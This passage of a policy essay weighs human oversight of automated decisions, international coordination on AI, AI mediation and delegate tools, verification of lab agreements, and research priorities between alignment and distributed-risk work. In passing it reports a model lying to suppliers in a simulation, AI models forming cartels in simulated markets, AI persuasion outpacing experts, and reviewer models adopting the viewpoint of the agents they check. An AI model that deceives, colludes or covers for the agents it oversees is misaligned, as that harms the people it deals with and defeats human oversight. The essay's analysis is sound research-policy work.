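Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the rules can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to show that human oversight works before adopting a system. One way to show this would be the test suggested earlier for benefits claims, which uses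 deliberately wrong recommendations.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the software. California's law forbids retaliation against employees who complain or help an investigation, but it doesn't expressly protect a reviewer whose boss thinks they overrule the software too often. A manager with 200 cases due by Friday, and a bonus for finishing on time, will approve nearly all of them. Keeping reviewers free to refuse would require limiting caseloads and protecting those who overrule the software.

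### What happens if others don't follow

Kulveit and colleagues call both kinds of measure stopgaps because companies and countries that accept limits on AI may lose ground to those that don't.

How serious this is depends on how many decisions the law reserves for people. A company with 1,000 staff might dismiss 50 people a year, and reviewing each case for two hours would cost it $6,000. If the same company made a million lending decisions a year, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 90 full-time reviewers and cost over $7 million at $80,000 per reviewer. Laws that reserve only rare and serious decisions for people should therefore survive competition much better than laws that cover every decision.

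A rule that applies to every employer in a market also doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to local rivals. A hospital or restaurant in California can't move its patients or diners to Nevada. A software company could move jobs there, but two hours of work per dismissal would give it little reason to do so.

International agreements can extend the same rule across borders. A 2024 EU directive on platform work requires all 27 member states to ensure by December 2026 that a human makes any decision to dismiss a platform worker or close their account. It protects the gig workers whom California left out, and no member state can attract companies by refusing to apply it.

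Enforcement is harder outside a body like the EU, but possible. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory that denies its workers union rights, including by blocking its goods. A future agreement could treat illegal automated decisions the same way. Inspectors would have to establish whether anybody had actually read the file, and a signature on a form would not be enough evidence.

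Taxes pose a larger problem because companies can report their profits in another country. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax. If a company reports profits in a country that charges 5%, another country where it operates can collect the missing 10 percentage points, so the company saves less by moving its profits. But if a country charged 50% on AI income, a company could still save up to 35 points by reporting that income elsewhere.

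The agreement is also weaker than it was. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies from its main top-up taxes, and the wider group accepted this in January 2026. Many of the largest AI companies are American. Also in June 2025, Canada dropped a 3% tax on large technology companies' online revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

A country could tax AI services where customers buy them, wherever the company keeps its profits or data centres. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax unless it gave up those customers. The Canadian case shows that a country may still back down if a larger trading partner objects, so a group of countries with a big combined market would have a better chance of keeping the tax. Past agreements suggest that such a group could manage a modest shared tax, but nothing so far suggests that it could agree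 to take half of all income from capital.

Defence, which California's law exempts, is the hardest case for requiring human decisions. Countries will be most reluctant to require them where they fear falling behind a military rival. But soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the oldest limits on what a government can do to its people. An agreement between rival armies would need inspection like that in the example of the two countries' cyber systems, where it led both sides to wait.

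### What better models would contribute

Alignment makes human review more useful. A well-trained model could report to the warehouse manager that its recommendation relies on one scanner's records and that it can't verify whether the scanner worked. It could refuse to invent a justification for a decision the manager had already made. Developers could also train models to refuse to help companies evade tax, though a model that follows its owner's instructions would still help the company pay as little as the law allows.

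Better models could also weaken the case for human reviewers. If the software made one mistake in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would rarely find anything to correct and would probably stop looking carefully. The argument for keeping them would then have to rest on their power to refuse, not their accuracy.

Model-level work offers little guidance on who should receive the income from AI. An accurate and obedient system would calculate a dividend correctly even if the government decided to halve it. It would also run the power station without the 195 workers, as its owner intended. Whether those workers get money, shares or a guaranteed right to either is a political decision.

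Training AI systems to refuse some orders could, however, replace part of the protection people provide by refusing them. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If police and military systems reliably behaved this way, a government that automated them would still face some resistance. But the developer would decide which orders the systems refused, and a government could choose a different model or train its own. A legal requirement that every such system meet the same standard would make that harder, provided people outside the government could check compliance.

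## AI tools that help people reach agreement

Many of the measures discussed so far work only if several parties adopt them together. A country that taxes AI income heavily may lose companies to one that doesn't, and a board that stops to consult its shareholders may lose business to a faster rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist the pressure to replace humans with AI to be displaced by those who give in. If so, the ability to make and keep agreements is itself a safeguard.

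AI tools that help people reach agreement matter less if the danger lies in a single misaligned model. The developer can retrain that model without anyone else's consent, and an agreement with rivals mainly gives the developer time to do it properly. In the distributed account, the problem may be that companies and governments would all like to slow down but won't do it alone, with no faulty model to retrain.

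To stop together, they need to find terms they can all accept, predict what will happen with and without a deal, and check that everyone keeps to it. People who can't attend the negotiations need someone to speak for them. Researchers have built or proposed AI tools for all of these tasks, and have done the most testing on tools that look for acceptable terms.

### The Habermas Machine

This line of research largely began with *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The team, working mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system that writes statements a group of people can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

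Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the members the leading drafts. The members then rank these drafts and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members hold a final vote without ever having talked to each other.

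The voting rule helps the system find compromises. Suppose the five members would rank three drafts like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | Lower the age now | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| **Two** | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now |
| **One** | Try it in local elections | Lower the age now | Keep it at 18 |

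If everyone voted only for their favourite, the local trial would come last with one vote. But when the system compares the drafts in pairs, the trial beats each of the others by three votes to two. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later review by some of the same researchers, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

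The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 British adults. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for writing statements their group preferred. The groups chose the system's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and little evidence of how the system would do against professional mediators. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. Its speed may matter more, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

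The discussions also brought people somewhat closer together. The difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. When a five-person group goes from three against two to four against one, the difference grows by 40 points, so the average effect was like one person changing sides in every five groups. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. The groups that preferred a human mediator's statement seemed to converge too, so the method of mediation may have contributed more than the AI did.

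The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

The experiments measured these changes right after the discussions, so we don't know whether the agreement lasted. The participants were individuals with opinions, not competing organisations, and they gave up nothing by agreeing because nobody had to act on the result. A company that agrees to pump less water gives up money and has to believe its rivals will pump less too.

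Once the outcome matters, people have a reason to lie. Suppose the two members who want to lower the voting age now pretend that the compromise, a local trial, would be the worst result. Keeping the age at 18 then beats the trial by four votes to one, and the election ends in a tie between lowering the age and keeping it. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the two liars have an even chance of getting what they wanted. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues accept that participants could learn to manipulate the system, and leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

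### Trials with more at stake

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test so far of these tools under pressure. It involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants wrote statements and voted on them online. A language model rewrote the most widely supported ones more clearly, and experts reviewed the new versions before a final vote. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza each held their own discussions before all three groups held a joint one.

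One method for finding common ground was to score each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. A statement with 95% support on one side and 50% on the other scores 50, so it ranks below one that 70% of each side supports. A large group therefore can't outvote a small one. Five of the final statements were addressed to world leaders, and at least 84% of participants on every side supported each of them.

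These people were dealing with an actual conflict, so the result is more relevant to rivals than an experiment about the voting age. But they had all chosen to work for peace, and as members of civil society they couldn't commit a government or an armed group to anything. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study and had few chances to make controlled comparisons, so it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. They also report that the United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform, including some that supported ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

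In a controlled trial, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), AI helped people think through an issue before they discussed it. During the discussion, the distance between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points on the trial's scale in the AI groups, 0.45 in groups that used a static version of the exercise, and 0.37 in the control groups. Over the whole trial, people changed their opinions by about the same amount in all three conditions, so the AI seems to have brought them closer together without making them change their minds more.

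Nobody has shown that this works for a whole town. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could at least check their own table's statement. But suppose 30% of residents oppose a plan and are spread evenly, three to a table. If every table's statement records only the majority view, the final statement will show unanimous support. In the 2024 experiments, the revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group, which would help if the effect held over all three rounds.

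Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free reasoning among citizens. Such a system might also learn to write bland statements that nobody objects to. It can instead report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which is often more useful to negotiators. The distributed account doesn't require everyone to think alike either, since the companies around an aquifer can disagree about almost everything as long as they agree on how much water to pump.

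Participation is a harder problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI help in reaching agreement, and a statement can't represent people who don't take part. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people join discussions that now involve dozens, but thinks democratic institutions can't yet govern this well.

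### Delegates that speak for a person

Even with an AI mediator, participants in the 2024 experiments needed about an hour for three questions. Few people could spend that long on every decision that affects them, so some researchers want to give each person an AI delegate.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such delegates hold discussions for their users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then looks for discussions it judges it has enough information to join, writes an opinion, ranks the proposed statements and sometimes adds one of its own. Users can correct or withdraw anything it has written. They also get a weekly email about the contribution that another AI system rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

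The delegates' opinions were too similar. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745 on a measure of similarity, where higher scores mean more similar opinions, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same few words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and delegates that users ran on their own systems were just as similar. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and users may really have agreed with each other. But the pattern suggests that the delegates' opinions came partly from the language model rather than from the users.

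These delegates look for a statement to share. A delegate that bargained would also make promises for its user, and its mistakes could do more harm. Suppose five companies share an aquifer, and each will cut its pumping only if enough of the others do. Two will join if at least two others do, two if at least three others do, and one only if all four others do. If the delegates report these conditions correctly, all five companies can sign. The delegates could also try out hundreds of combinations of limits and dates, which would take people many meetings.

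Now suppose a delegate wrongly reports that one of the companies needing two others will never cut back. The company that needed all four others drops out, leaving three. The two that needed three others then drop out, and the last company won't act alone, so one unfaithful delegate has prevented an agreement that every company wanted.

Delegates are a network-level measure that depends on model-level alignment. Developers would have to train them to represent a person's views accurately, including unusual ones, and to ask the person when they don't know. The weekly email can help a user correct an opinion the delegate has published, but if the delegate has signed a contract by mistake, a user who finds out a week later may not be able to cancel it.

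### Forecasts that both sides can use

Parties may also fail to agree because they expect different things to happen. One company might think the aquifer will run dry in 10 years while another thinks it will last 40. A forecasting aid could give both companies the same estimates of what the water level will be if they keep pumping and what it will be if they cut back.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps people make predictions. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people answer six forecasting questions. Those with a GPT-4 assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker assistant that didn't discuss predictions. But an assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as a careful one, so part of the benefit may have come from talking the question through. The experiment didn't test whether rivals who shared a forecast were more likely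 to reach a deal.

The companies could agree today, without settling their disagreement, that everyone will cut pumping by 30% if the water falls below a certain mark within five years. The optimistic company can sign because it expects never to have to cut. The forecasting aid would help them choose the mark, and a gauge in the ground would show whether the water had fallen below it.

A good forecast can also make things worse. If a company learns that the aquifer will be empty in ten years and that nothing will stop its rivals from pumping, it has a reason to pump faster while water remains. The companies therefore need both a shared forecast and a way to hold each other to their promises.

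### Checking that everyone keeps the agreement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

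Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they want tools first. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by defecting, and no AI company thinks it can slow down alone. As in the off-switch game, a company may be willing to wait if it is confident enough that the others are too.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part because the two countries don't trust each other. Large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, so inspectors would have something physical to look for.

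Random inspections can be effective. Suppose a company has 100 computing halls and is secretly training a forbidden model in five of them. Inspectors who visit ten halls at random have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If they choose ten again each month, the chance rises to about 88% within four months. These visits can't detect training in a hall that isn't on the inspectors' list, so they would also need to check electricity use and chip sales.

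Better research methods are harder to detect, because they could let a company build a stronger model with the same number of chips. Detecting them requires somebody inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

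Embedded evaluators could see research plans and test results but, as METR found at Anthropic, they may not be free to publish much of what they learn. But a rival doesn't need to see the evidence to stay in an agreement, only a reliable answer to a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic has gone over the agreed limit. An AI inspector might be able to read the confidential records, answer yes or no, and delete what it read. Both companies would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult when models like GPT-5.6 Sol tend to accept the point of view of the agents they review.

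An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, includes a version in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. If each company hired its own auditor, it could pick a lenient one. Because all the developers pause together, a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by admitting that its model is dangerous. But a company that was already behind might want a pause and submit a dangerous model on purpose to get one.

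Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Inspections can show each side what the other is doing, but they can't keep either side in an agreement. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. The inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

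### Whether a mediator could steer the result

All these tools put an AI system between people who are making up their minds, and AI has become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which either an AI system or a person tried to persuade 6,923 people in text chats. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

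In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the chat. Professional fundraising canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

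An AI mediator is supposed to help people agree without arguing for a side, but it writes the text everyone reads, so whoever builds it could make one position sound slightly more reasonable in every draft. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between the slant of the Habermas Machine's statements and the direction in which people's views moved. This is reassuring, but only about a system that nobody had built to steer people. The October 2026 trial is less reassuring. Its researchers argue that the AI didn't steer people, since opinions changed by the same amount without it, but opinions can change by the same amount in a different direction.

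The persuasion study also suggests some protections. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write short messages at a human pace, so groups could set the same limits for a mediator. They could also use two mediators from different companies and compare their drafts, and somebody other than the mediator could check its facts.

Delaying the final vote might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. Steering would therefore matter most when people vote straight after the discussion. Honest agreement may fade in the same way, which is another reason to find out how long the Habermas Machine's effects last.

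### Cartels and governments

A cartel also needs terms its members accept and a way to catch those who cheat. AI models have already formed cartels in simulated markets, and a tool that detected members undercutting the agreed price would help such cartels last.

Requiring everyone affected to take part would block some collusion through these tools. If three drinks companies all support a minimum price but only 5% of their customers do, the method that Konya and colleagues used would score the proposal at 5. The companies would prefer a tool that left the customers out, so competition authorities would have to treat an agreement made through an AI mediator like any other. The authorities would also need to allow for agreements that protect the public, such as a joint slowdown by AI companies, which might otherwise look like a cartel.

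Small groups can usually organise without much help. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few firms with a lot to gain will organise more easily than a large public whose members each gain a little. For example, 100,000 customers can't all meet to oppose a price that three companies agreed on over lunch. Cheap tools for reaching agreement could therefore help the public more than they help cartels, as long as the public can get tools about as good as the cartels have.

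Governments could misuse the information these tools collect. A ranking that shows which statements unite a protest movement also shows which ones divide it, and a government could use that to split the movement. An independent body could run the discussions, publish the results and keep individual votes private. This would be much harder to guarantee in an authoritarian state, where the government could demand the data.

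Agreement also doesn't give people the power to act on it. The 195 power station workers whom AI replaced could use a mediator to agree unanimously on what they want from the owner, but they still couldn't strike to get it.

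## Dividing effort between models and networks

Most of the measures described so far need researchers or money, and both are limited. A graduate student can study how to train one model or how the wishes of many people could guide it, but seldom has time for both. A funder who pays for one kind of work has less left for the other. What researchers and funders choose depends partly on where they think the danger lies.

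### How Critch scored ten research fields

Critch (2020) made such a choice openly in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, four months before he published the Production Web. He gave each of ten fields a score out of ten for how much new work in it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. He also scored how neglected each field was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary.

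| Field | What researchers try to do | Usefulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference learning** | Teach a system what a person wants | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Robustness** | Keep a system reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | Train several agents together by trial and error | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent foundations** | Explain in theory how agents reason and decide | 3 | 8 | 7 |
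| **Side-effect minimisation** | Stop a system from doing unintended damage during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Human-robot interaction** | Help people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| **Fairness** | Make a system's decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Computational social choice** | Turn many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Interpretability** | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
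| **Accountability** | Hold people and companies responsible for their systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". The number of people involved explains them better than whether a field deals with single models or networks. Critch labels each field by the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems it applies to. The three fields that need no people average 2, the four that involve one person average 4.75, and the three that involve several people average 7. The split between models and networks fits less well because interpretability, which usually deals with one model at a time, ties for the top score, while training several agents together scores only 2.

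He gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. He thought alignment research in general had a similar drawback, because it would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

Critch's case for computational social choice assumes that alignment succeeds. Companies would sell aligned systems widely, and millions of these systems, each serving its own user, would interact faster than people could follow. Other algorithms would then have to check that the overall result was good for people, and somebody would have to decide what "good" meant when people disagreed. The simulated election inside the Habermas Machine is a small example of this work. Critch didn't want to leave the problem to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied it couldn't tell whether the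 systems' answers were reasonable.

On accountability, he compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to make a synthetic virus and must follow safety rules and accept outside audits. In 2020 an AI company could develop almost any algorithm in private without meeting any such requirements. He hoped that researchers who learned to hold an AI system accountable would start to hold the company that built it accountable too.

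Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for what governments would demand over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can easily dismiss a rule as impossible if the method needed to meet it is ten years away, but less easily if the method already exists. He rated interpretability highly, in part because countries may find it easier to make treaties if they can understand each other's AI systems.

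Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, replied that governments often don't need new research. Regulators already require medical equipment makers to document how they develop and test each product, and can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI today. This is a good objection to waiting, although auditors would learn more from a company's records if somebody could also explain how its model makes decisions.

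### Whether alignment research only speeds up releases

In a comment on Critch's post, Paul Christiano questioned the claim that alignment and reliability research mostly brings release dates forward. On that view, if a company will release an assistant once it makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks, better methods might let it reach that standard in 2027 instead of 2028, but the assistant it sold would be no more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better methods would also make the released assistant more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that it can roughly be treated as the only factor.

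The Vending-Bench results give Christiano some support. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than the models before it, but Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers. If Anthropic released models only when they reached a fixed standard of honesty, we would expect them to behave more alike. However, this is one simulation, and companies may have stricter standards for mistakes that customers notice.

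### Shah's case for intent alignment

Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety plan, reached a different conclusion from Critch. He guessed that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. He was comparing the Production Web with a similar story that presented the disaster as an alignment failure. In both stories, AI systems pursue the wrong aims and people fail to coordinate, and Shah thought that greatly reducing either problem would make the disaster implausible. He also thought that a researcher's interest in a topic mattered more than which of the two topics it was.

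He makes a more specific argument in his comments on Critch's scores. Governments tend to state their demands in ordinary language, for example that an AI system must not deceive people into thinking it is human. Developers then have to work out which behaviour this rules out, train the system to avoid it, and make sure the system still avoids it in unfamiliar situations. The training step is close to preference learning and the last step is robustness, the two fields that Critch gave a score of 1.

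This reply is strong because Critch's own aim was to help governments get what they demand. But it doesn't help a government decide what to demand, or whose wishes should count when an AI system's users want different things. Those questions belong to computational social choice and politics.

In 2020 Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment at 10% if people worried about the long-term future did no extra work to prevent it. He kept the figure that low because companies already have strong reasons to solve the problem. He suggested that he and Critch might agree about those incentives and disagree mainly about governance, since he was much more optimistic that society would handle the remaining problems without special effort.

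The online essay *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* expresses a similar doubt. Its author found little compelling explanation of how interactions between many aligned AI systems could be catastrophic. A commenter added that people in AI governance have always cared about the risks of many systems, and should, but saw no reason for these risks to make alignment researchers look beyond single systems. The author replied that a developer might be confident about one copy of a system but not about 1,000 copies working together. The July 2026 attack supports this reply, because its causes included training agents to cooperate, which alignment researchers are better placed to study than lawyers or officials.

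### How many people do each kind of work

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists power-seeking AI among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". It compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are, and how much extra effort would help. Its profile of gradual disempowerment draws on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and contains a written assessment but no scores.

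80,000 Hours thinks gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe but is very unsure how likely this is. Some versions might even turn out well, with people living happily in a society run by benevolent AI. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which interventions would help, so it mainly recommends research to understand the problem better. It thinks more people should work on the issue, and names only four organisations where they might do this research.

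80,000 Hours warns that its ranking of problems is uncertain and probably wrong in some ways. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists the relative importance of gradual disempowerment and deliberate power grabs among the things its author wishes people understood better.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of how people divide their effort. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so the non-technical share has risen from a quarter to almost half.

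Many policy researchers study how governments should regulate individual models, so not all of this non-technical work is network-level. The technical figures are easier to interpret. The groups listed under each heading add up to 122 people in interpretability and only 11 in "multi-agent alignment", which is less than 2% of the technical total. The analysis also counts 18 people at three of the four organisations that 80,000 Hours names, though they work on other subjects too. The fourth, Coefficient Giving, is mainly a funder.

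These numbers are rough. The author guessed the figure for each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another suspected that the total was much too low. The list also puts each organisation under only one heading and leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in interactions between AI systems. But even if three times as many people worked on multi-agent alignment as the list shows, they would make up only about one in 20 of the technical total.

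A small field can look attractive under the method 80,000 Hours uses. According to *Against neglectedness*, the method multiplies three things: the good done by solving a given share of a problem, the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and the percentage increase that an extra person or dollar provides. Ten recruits would nearly double a field of 11 people but add less than 2% to a field of 600. If the other two factors were equal, the recruits would do about 55 times as much good in the smaller field.

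*Against neglectedness* argues that this gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. That is a danger here, since a field may have stayed small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. He has published a list of research projects and thinks even a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

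### A simple model of the choice

We can state the disagreement more exactly with a simple model and illustrative numbers. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe caused by a single agent and q the probability of a distributed one. One more unit of model-level work, say ten years of one researcher's time, reduces p by a fraction a and q by a fraction b. One more unit of network-level work reduces them by fractions c and d.

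Model-level work then reduces the total risk by ap + bq, and network-level work reduces it by cp + dq. If d is greater than b, network-level work is better when

q/p > (a − c)/(d − b)

With a = 4%, b = 1%, c = 1% and d = 3%, the right-hand side is 3/2, so network-level work is the better choice only if distributed catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as likely as single-agent catastrophe. If both risks are 10%, a unit of model-level work reduces the total by 0.5 percentage points and a unit of network-level work reduces it by 0.4. If the distributed risk, q, is 20% instead, the reductions are 0.6 and 0.7 points, so network-level work is better.

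People disagree widely about q/p. In 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through a race between cultures and about 3% to a takeover by a single power. These figures suggest a ratio above 3, which favours network-level work, though they aren't exactly q and p. The commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* put the risk of gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of the risk from misaligned AI, which favours work on models. Someone who accepted Shah's 10% for p would choose network-level work only if they thought q was above 15%.

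The dispute over whether aligned systems would be enough comes down to b. The table shows how much b matters if the other numbers stay the same.

| Reduction in q from model-level work (b) | Network-level work is better if q/p is above |
|---|---|
| **−1%** | 0.75 |
| **1%** | 1.5 |
| **2%** | 3 |
| **3% or more** | Never |

If aligned advisers would warn people in time and help them coordinate, as Greenblatt expects, b could be as large as d. If a is also larger than c, work on models would be the better choice no matter how much more likely distributed catastrophe was, because it would reduce that risk at least as much as work on networks would and reduce single-agent risk more. If aligned systems only helped their owners compete, b would be close to zero. It would be negative if alignment research did more to rush AI into use than to make it safe for society, as Critch fears.

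The disagreement about release dates also affects *a*. If alignment research mostly brought releases forward and *a* were only 1%, alignment research would reduce single-agent risk no more than network-level work does, so network-level work would be better no matter how small *q* was.

Network-level measures may also achieve less than their supporters hope, which would make d smaller. A commenter on the project list *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* doubted that designing AI to complement workers would do more than slightly delay full automation. If network-level work reduced q by only 1.5%, distributed catastrophe would have to be more than six times as likely for that work to be the better choice.

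These values also change as people join a field, because they usually do the most promising work first. If enough people worked on models to lower a from 4% to 2%, the required ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Someone who thought the two risks were equally likely should then switch to network-level work, even if their view of each risk hadn't changed.

The value of one more person can therefore differ greatly from the value of a large programme. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* gives an extreme example, in which one person expects each new recruit to do ten times as much good as a second person expects. But the second person probably thinks humanity should invest about 10,000 times as much in the problem as the first does, because a hundred recruits wouldn't come close to solving it. Similarly, a government can't work out from Shah's claim about one more researcher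 how much to spend on preventing distributed risk.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, anyone can move a unit of work from one problem to the other. For research on gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours recommends backgrounds in subjects such as history, economics and political science, as well as AI. Christiano considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. Suppose an economist would achieve a full unit of work on AI taxes, but only a tenth of a unit on interpretability. If both risks were 10%, she would reduce the total by 0.4 percentage points by working on taxes and 0.05 by working on interpretability, so she should work on taxes even though the model's result favours work on AI models.

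Institutions have even less freedom to switch. California's legislators couldn't have retrained an AI model instead of passing the law on dismissals, and a small AI company can't write a treaty. The model for dividing effort is most useful to funders and people early in their careers, who can still choose between the two kinds of work.

Some measures reduce both risks. Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could find a misaligned model and also give rivals enough confidence to slow down together. If both risks were 10%, and a unit of this work reduced p by 3% and q by 2.5%, the total would fall by 0.55 percentage points. That would be a larger total reduction than either of the other two options would achieve, although this work would not be the best way to reduce either risk alone.

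Work on aligning single systems may also have to come first. A commenter on Critch's post gave the example of an AI agent that helps two people draw up a contract under rules set by a third. Nobody could build a trustworthy version without first knowing how to make an agent do what one person wants. Vanessa Kosoy argued more generally that if progress on aligning AI with society depends on a breakthrough in aligning single systems, researchers should work on that breakthrough first.

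Human leverage may be hard to regain once lost, which is a reason to do the other kind of work first. Suppose a funder can pay for one unit of work now and another in ten years, both risks are 10%, and a second unit of the same kind achieves half as much as the first. Suppose also that in ten years workers can no longer strike, so d has fallen from 3% to 1%.

| Now | In ten years | Total reduction in risk |
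|---|---|---|
| **Model-level** | Model-level | 0.75 points |
| **Model-level** | Network-level | 0.70 points |
| **Network-level** | Model-level | 0.90 points |
| **Network-level** | Network-level | 0.50 points |

The funder should start with network-level work, even though a unit of model-level work would do more good today, because, unlike alignment research, work on workers' bargaining power can't be postponed. This holds only if alignment research will be just as useful in ten years. If a company might build a dangerous misaligned system within three years, the funder would have to fund alignment research first, because the results would be useless after a disaster.
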